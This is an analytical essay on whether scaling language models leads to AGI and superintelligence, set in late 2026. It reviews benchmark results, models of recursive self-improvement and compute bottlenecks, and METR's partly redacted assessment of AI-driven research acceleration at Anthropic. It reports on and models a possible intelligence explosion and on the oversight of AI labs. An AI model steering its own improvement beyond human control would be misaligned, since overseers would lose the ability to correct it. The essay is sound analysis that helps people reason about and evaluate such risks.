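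GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts had made subtle mistakes. The one problem that no agent solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve.

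Without web access, Astra and Opus still solved 46 problems each, so the models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. But they also had to adapt the published formulas. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged in the four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, and some experts had used AI to prepare their solutions, so information may have leaked to the models. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain a score of 49 out of 50. Faulty marking may also have hidden earlier progress. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

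Some well-known claims about what AI can't do are no longer true. The new proofs are further evidence against Cao's doubt about new ideas, and a horizon of more than a day of skilled work is further evidence against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus said that models depended on people to frame tasks and correct mistakes. People still framed the tasks in these physics problems, but the model's answers exposed the experts' mistakes.

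That remaining dependence may explain why AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. An agent working on a famous conjecture has an exact statement to prove, whereas a physicist has to build a theory, find an interesting question about it and turn the question into a calculation before there is anything to check. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and when asked for new problems, they tend to focus on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues haven't measured either tendency, and they accept that other researchers may have had different experiences.

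### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) is a later, interactive version of the puzzles on which o3 did well. A player enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to win. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, but in March 2026 frontier models scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

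This looked like excellent evidence that models couldn't learn in new situations, but it lasted only about half a year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. A model can therefore seem to lack an ability partly because of the memory system around it.

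ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. By Chollet's own standard of efficient learning, this result is strong evidence that the gains are general. But Astra's enormous training gave it prior experience that a member of the public doesn't have.

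There are two reasons to be careful. ARC Prize publishes some of the games, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones, though the main scores come from unpublished games. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call Astra an AGI. The result also doesn't show whether a model can learn over months, because a game is short enough for the software to preserve what the model needs to remember.

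### Paid projects and open-ended research

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent must complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

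*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects, of which the best agent completed 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported the results from July 2026: 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The best result therefore rose from 6 successful projects to about 39 in eight months. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

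The projects average about 25 hours, which is close to METR's 27-hour horizon, but the best agent succeeded at about one in six rather than half. The comparison is rough because a few very long projects may raise the average and METR's figure is four months newer. Many of the projects also involve 3D design, video or audio, so a model may fail because it can't see or hear its own work well enough rather than because the project is open-ended. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models used stronger agent software, so the models themselves may not account for the whole gain.

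In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated checkable from open-ended work more directly, using the test that Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for running experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

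The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The human reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had asked other AI systems to criticize their work, and these systems identified many of the faults the reviewers later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continued in the same direction.

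Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same problems. Developers have since released stronger models. But in physics, Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty with changing direction, so the problem is less likely to be limited to one test.

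METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

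### Three explanations of the pattern

The models may have one general ability that is growing in every field but has got further in some than in others. If so, today's weaknesses are mostly delays, and extra training on mathematics and code should also improve a model's work in unrelated fields that nobody trained it for. METR found some evidence for this view in the similar exponential trends across other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. If a field's horizon were 100 times shorter than the one for software but doubled equally fast, it would be between six and seven doublings behind, or about two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

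Outsiders can't easily check whether the gains are general, because the leading companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. If horizons grow in ten fields, the cause could be one general ability or ten separate training programmes. It is also unclear what it means for growth to be uneven. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how much better. Going from 2.5 to 16.1 percent on freelance projects could therefore be a larger advance than going from 30 to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

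Alternatively, developers may have trained models in many separate skills. In that case, models should score poorly on a new kind of task, even one that is easy to check, until developers train them on something similar. The other two explanations predict reasonable scores from the start, either because the ability is general or because the task is easy to check. The first ARC-AGI-3 results fit the separate-skills explanation, since the answers were easy to check and the best models scored almost nothing. Scores then rose rapidly, which also fits if developers trained models on similar games, but would be strong evidence of general ability if they didn't. Epoch AI's finding that progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML is also weak evidence for separate skills.

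The physics results are the best evidence against that explanation. A company could train its models on physics in general, but it is unlikely to have trained them on each of 50 unpublished calculations from eleven areas. Pretraining on nearly everything people have written gives a model some grounding in almost every field, and the best models can adapt what they have learned. Their ability looks fairly general, at least across fields with a large literature and clear answers.

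The third explanation is that researchers have mostly tested what they can score easily. Automatic marking is much faster than expert marking, which takes days. Hard tasks are expensive to test however they are marked. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks in closed test environments sacrifice validity for convenience, because they may not measure the ability that people care about.

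If this is right, the same piece of work should get much lower marks from an expert than from an automatic test, even in software, where models have had the most training. The first two explanations give no particular reason to expect this gap, since the field and the model are the same in both cases. METR did find that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole, and that agents did worse on messier tasks, which are more like real jobs.

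Data from inside the companies suggest that the effect is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers the benchmark horizons from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some real tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If nobody could fulfill a fifth of the requests at every length, even a perfect system would never do better than 80 percent. But only a very large error would remove a gap of this size.

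The selection of tests can't fully explain the results. Mathematicians put a prize on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, long before anyone used it to test language models, and freelance clients wanted their projects done whether or not a computer could mark them. Most plausibly, models have a fairly general and quickly improving ability to solve well-defined problems, but the available tests make it look more general than it is because they rarely require a model to decide what is worth doing or when to start again. Separate training probably adds to the unevenness, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

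### General enough for which AGI?

The same evidence gives different answers under different definitions of AGI.

| AGI means | How the evidence stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Broad ability and strong performance in many fields (Chen and his co-authors) | Met, and more clearly than when they wrote |
| The level of the median person on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Arguably close, though open-ended work and lasting learning remain doubtful |
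| A well-educated adult's breadth and depth in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown, since strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met on the paid projects tested |
| Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Met within one set of games but not shown beyond it |

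The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test than the median-person definition requires. Most people couldn't produce an architect's drawings or a professional animation, so an agent that succeeds at 16 percent of such projects may already do better at them than the median person. But the agent falls far short of outperforming people at most paid work.

The mathematical proofs would not raise a model's total score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. They also would not be evidence that the model had gained the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked.

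For forecasters who define AGI as the automation of AI research, the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues are more relevant than most benchmark scores. The agents could already do the programming, but they failed to choose convincing tests or abandon weak ideas. If developers fixed only those weaknesses, a system could meet this definition of AGI and still fail at most of the freelance projects.

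## Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

AI agents already do much of the programming behind the next generation of AI, but are still poor at deciding what to research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If better models speed up the development of still better ones, AI progress could accelerate. Most arguments that AGI leads to superintelligence rely on this feedback loop.

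AI speeding up its own improvement is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about how strong the feedback has to be before the name applies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any case of AI helping to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. By that definition it has already begun. Anthropic reserves the name for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Two researchers at METR (2026), who co-wrote a paper on the economics of the subject, found the term so confusing that they stopped using it in a technical sense. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

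AI can therefore make better AI arrive sooner without the loop sustaining itself. The loop is self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating even with the same chips and no extra people.

### A simple model

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it can do on a given set of chips, and let *R* be all the research that has gone into it so far. The simplest model has two equations:

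*S* = *R*^*r*

d*R*/d*t* = *S*

In the first, *r* measures how much progress research produces. The second assumes that AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does research twice as fast.

To double *S*, the total research *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI that does it is twice as fast. The time a doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took, is

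2^(1/*r*) / 2

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 11 percent less time. With *r* at 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35 percent longer. When *r* is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and takes the same time as the last, so the software improves at a steady exponential rate.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
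|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | About 3 years |
| 1 | The same length | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | About 27 years |

Research gets harder in all three rows, as Thorstad says. The loop sustains itself only if the AI speeds up quickly enough to make up for this, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes something close to that. The software also keeps improving in all three rows, so a loop that doesn't sustain itself can still produce a lot of progress.

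Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, which isn't the same as a thousand times as intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because it amounts to running a thousand times as many AI workers on the same chips. He considers this something of a lower bound, since those workers could also try to make AI more intelligent.

### Estimating *r* from past progress

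Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that *r* is probably above 1. It defines the loop narrowly, as one in which AI systems do every task in AI research and development and software progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

No such system exists, so Forethought, a research organisation, estimates *r* from the years when people did the research. In the model, software quality grows *r* times as fast as total research on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of total research gives *r*.

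Forethought bases its estimate of software progress mainly on language models. An Epoch AI analysis found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given standard halved every 3.6 months, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that drop. Forethought settles on a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running, which means software efficiency roughly quadruples each year.

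Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. If their total effort had doubled each year, *r* would be 2, because software improved fourfold a year, which is two doublings. For *r* to be below 1, effort must have grown more than fourfold a year. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so AI that took over the research could overcome the diminishing returns.

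The value of *r* depends heavily on the field. In image recognition, the compute needed for training halved only every 16 months, so if research effort had doubled each year there too, *r* would be 0.75. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the types saw basically no improvement over several decades. However, these figures measure only efficiency. Counting new abilities as well would raise *r*, and Forethought thinks they may have contributed even more to recent progress than efficiency did.

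A more serious problem is that the historical gains may not have come from research alone. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew as developers bought more compute. If larger training runs produced much of what looks like software progress, *r* on a fixed stock of chips would be lower than past growth suggests.

### Whether the loop would run out of chips

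Improving AI takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. If a laboratory had a million artificial researchers but the same data centre, they might have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a rough formula that other researchers have used:

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With this change to the simple model and *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 22 percent longer than the last instead of 11 percent less time, and *r* has to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

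Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, the bottleneck would disappear and the threshold would return to 1. This is plausible for experiments on small models. It is less plausible if researchers must train models near the frontier to learn what they need, because the experiments then grow with each generation of models.

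Greenblatt's formula also assumes a particular trade-off between labour and compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if both are needed, like left and right shoes. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which applies to AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in their baseline model, but as complements when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The first result would allow a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips and the second would probably prevent one, so the data did not settle whether such an explosion is possible.

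### The time each generation takes

In the simple model, *r* above 1 leads to the absurd result of infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, they all happen within about four and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. Such a curve can still fit well for years before something stops the growth.

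Ord argues that one obstacle to growth heading for infinity on a finite date is the *generation time*, the time an AI takes to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. The simple model leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that such growth is impossible unless the generation time also falls towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation.

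If a generation could never take less than a month, the model would stop being realistic once the doubling time fell to one month. With *r* at 1.2 and an initial doubling time of six months, that would happen after about 16 doublings, when the software would already be tens of thousands of times as efficient as at the start. Ord's point is a good reason to reject literal singularities, but it is much less reassuring about superintelligence, because progress could still be faster than exponential if each monthly generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

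### Naam's estimate

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes the theory that each generation of AI builds a better successor, and does so faster than the last generation did. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

For example, suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement a fixed fraction as large. The loop sustains itself only if that fraction is at least 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, the fraction is between 0.1 and 0.2, so an initial gain of 10 percent leads to a further 1 to 2 percent, then to much smaller gains, and the total levels off at 11 to 12.5 percent. AI would speed up progress somewhat, but most progress would still come from people, money and chips.

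Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find, and that companies already need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain their present pace. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also said in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Newer evidence from inside Anthropic challenges that claim, though a company's progress could speed up a great deal without the acceleration becoming runaway.

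The two METR researchers are less confident than either Forethought or Naam. They consider the link between better AI and faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and compute, and AI whose skills are too specialised to help with research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

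### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but the team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

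METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted growth rates to the scores before and after October 2025 and compared them.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
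| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in nearly two. METR finds a smaller speedup when it includes other developers, and offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case its later growth looks too steep and the true speedup is less than 1.9 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

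All these numbers come from tasks with clear answers, and METR considers their link to broader ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so fewer hard questions remain to distinguish its newest models.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. METR says the estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025.

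METR had access to Anthropic's internal figures on training compute, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing during the earlier period, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster than before.

However, companies also use chips to test research ideas, not just to train the final model, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for these tests, because otherwise the extra ideas will go untested. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

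In a rough calculation where labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for the other 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 0.55 attributes 44 percent to AI labour. This assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, and having an incentive to do so doesn't prove that it did.

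Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may have indirectly caused the rest, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful. As with scaling, the direct effect has to be distinguished from the total effect. METR's figure could be close to the total effect of AI, and Tadepalli's close to the direct effect. Only the direct effect matters for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement on a fixed supply of chips.

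An acceleration of this size has happened before, probably for a different reason. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time of the shift to reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it mostly covers the faster period after that change. But a similar shift in late 2025 could look very much like self-improvement on a chart, and METR needed its interviews and internal data to distinguish the two.

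### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check how METR did so, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe.

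This is almost exactly what is needed to estimate *r*. A reader who knew how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved and how much research that had taken could compare the two growth rates, as Forethought does. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the question, but it would have allowed other people to make their own estimates.

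There are good reasons to trust METR's account of what it saw. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), although it does accept free use of their models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it future access. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that.

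METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

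The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold of 2 by early November. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

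### Experiments on programmers

Unlike benchmark trends, a randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI, at least for one part of the work. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took about 20 percent longer on average when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about research today, because the models were much weaker and it came partly from inexperience with AI tools. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them. AI companies have relied on such surveys.

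METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the design stopped working. Many developers had come to expect so much from AI that they either would not take part if they might have to work without it or held back the tasks it would help with most. The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect.

This kind of selection hides some of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and the other five to 9 hours each, so the whole list takes 55 hours instead of 100. If the developer refuses to risk having to do the first five by hand and submits only the others, the experiment will show a time saving of 10 percent, even though AI saves 45 percent across all ten tasks.

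Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises basic questions about the survey, including how Anthropic worded it and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) said that the results of an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

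A survey from METR (2026) distinguishes between two meanings of "more productive". Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more useful the results are to a person or team. If AI lets someone build a chart in an hour instead of a week, the gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is probably small if nobody would have spent a week on that chart.

### From lines of code to research

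In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid asking people how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results, and that AI helps only with the coding. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by

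8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Output still rises nearly threefold if coding and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes. If they are closer complements, extra code adds little on its own, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a great deal of time for other work. If they are closer substitutes, researchers would move much of their time into coding and could write eight times as much code with a smaller gain in speed.

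A bigger worry is that some of the eightfold increase may come from wordier code. In the 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to comparable pieces of work when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's rough central guess, the real increase would be 4.4-fold and researchers' output would roughly double. Kwa also suspects that some of the new code is barely useful, and that people write more of it because it has become fun. However, his model counts only AI's help with code, which could make its estimate too low. His best estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

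Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because experiments still need compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research overall about 1.8 times as fast. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI gives the same speed-up. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because Kwa's figure describes an earlier quarter and both the formula and the 80 percent are rough judgements.

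### Whether the loop sustains itself

Judging by the evidence from Anthropic, AI is probably making better AI arrive sooner, so there is a working loop in the weak sense. METR's finding is more convincing than a company's own announcement, and Kwa reached a compatible figure by a different method. Neither could compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI, and the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The evidence also covers only one company, although Anthropic has had the most detailed outside assessment so far.

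Nobody has shown that the loop sustains itself. In the simple model, software quality grows each year *r* times as fast as total research. If AI doubled the amount of research done this year, software would improve twice as fast whether *r* was 0.7 or 1.2, so we can't tell from a single speedup whether the loop is self-sustaining. Without further outside help, the pace would then keep rising if *r* was 1.2, but fall if *r* was 0.7 because ideas would become harder to find.

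Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration does compound. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the best reason to take the possibility seriously: METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If returns had already been falling steeply, METR might well have noticed. But the details are redacted, and Anthropic's spending on chips can hide a bottleneck that would appear if the spending stopped, because a loop that needs three times as much compute every year is not self-sustaining.

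People also still do a crucial part of the work. METR reported that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In April Anthropic said that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering rather than in research judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also did badly at research judgement. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, people will increasingly become the bottleneck.

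Language models could help lead to superintelligence even if the self-improvement loop still depends on people. Language models write Anthropic's code, and if they help someone discover a working form of continual learning, they will have contributed to AGI even if the resulting system is not much like them. Scaling would then have led to AGI partly by producing better research assistants, and its contribution would depend on how much sooner they brought about the discovery.

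## Evidence that would tell a real path from a story

People who believe in the path and people who think it is a commercial story can both feel confirmed by the same new model. The believers expected a better model, and most critics never denied that one would come. An observation helps decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

### How far one observation should move the odds

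Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | real path) / P(observation | story)

"Real path" here means that scaling, in the broad sense, leads to AGI and then to superintelligence. "Story" means that models keep improving in commercially valuable ways that don't lead there. The probabilities in the example below are invented.

A chief executive's confident announcement that AGI is near is weak evidence that the path is real, because the company needs investors whether or not it is. Suppose the chance of such an announcement is 95 percent if the path is real and 90 percent if it is a story. The announcement then raises the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which moves a reader from 50 percent to 51 percent.

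Now suppose a researcher chooses a task that no model can do, fixes the pass mark and the deadline, and predicts that a model will pass. Suppose also that the chance of a pass is 60 percent if the path is real and 10 percent if it is a story. If a reader starts out 50 percent confident that the path is real, a pass multiplies the odds by six and raises that confidence to 86 percent. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.90 and lowers it to 31 percent.

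On the same numbers, an executive's doubts would be stronger evidence than an executive's confidence. The chance that an executive makes no confident announcement is 5 percent if the path is real and 10 percent if it isn't, so silence halves the odds that the path is real. It would take about 33 confident announcements to match one successful risky forecast, and only if the executives had reached their views independently.

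The researcher also has to publish the failures. Someone who makes ten such forecasts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success even if the path is a story (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65), and is almost certain to have one if the path is real. If the researcher publishes one success and omits the other forecasts, the odds that the path is real should therefore rise by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 6.

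### Tests for each link

Most of the useful tests change one possible cause and leave the others alone.

| Link and test | If the path is real | If it is a story | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs to AGI: more compute, same methods | Loss falls, and ability at unfamiliar tasks keeps rising | Loss falls, but gains on unfamiliar tasks fade | Loss falls reliably, and abilities follow unevenly |
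| LLMs to AGI: work that developers did not train for | Good results at the first attempt | Poor results until developers train on similar work | Strong on unpublished physics, weak on open-ended research |
| LLMs to AGI: growth in compute slows | Progress slows too | Scores on familiar tests keep rising through targeted training | No clean case |
| AGI to superintelligence: growth in compute slows | AI researchers keep progress accelerating on the same chips | Progress soon slows | No clean case |
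| AGI to superintelligence: researchers lose AI help | Useful findings drop sharply, and by more with each generation of models | Researchers write less code but find out almost as much | Trials of programmers only, none of frontier research |
| Both links: outsiders with full access repeat the work | They get the same results | The effects shrink or disappear | Partial access at one company, with key evidence redacted |

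If growth in compute slows, progress should slow too if scale drives it, but should continue if AI can sustain its own improvement. Supporters need to say beforehand which of these two links they are testing, because the slowdown tests nothing if they would count either outcome as a success.

A company could test the second link by keeping its research chips fixed for two years. In the simple model of self-improvement, where AI does all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes six months, three doublings take about 16 months if *r* is 1.2 and about 25 months if *r* is 0.7, a difference large enough to notice. A real result would be harder to interpret because people still do part of the research. No company is likely to run this test while its rivals keep buying chips.

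Taking AI away from researchers is easier, but METR had trouble repeating its trial of programmers because many refused to work without AI. A laboratory could instead randomly assign projects to teams with this year's model or last year's, then have outside experts grade the findings without knowing which team produced them. The projects would have to include choosing a question as well as writing code, since current agents are much worse at choosing questions.

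### What RAND would look for

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on scaling to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. In early 2026 they estimated that frontier runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They would look at whether the larger models can handle unfamiliar reasoning, questions of cause and effect, and long, multi-step problems. Robust success on these tasks would strongly support the view that present methods are enough, while continued brittleness would strengthen the case for a new architecture. They wouldn't treat a lower loss as decisive, because both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising.

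This is a good test of whether the whole programme is working, but it measures the effect of compute poorly because a $10 billion run will probably use newer data and methods than a $1 billion run did. To isolate the effect of compute, the developer would also have to train smaller models with the same newer data and methods and publish the results.

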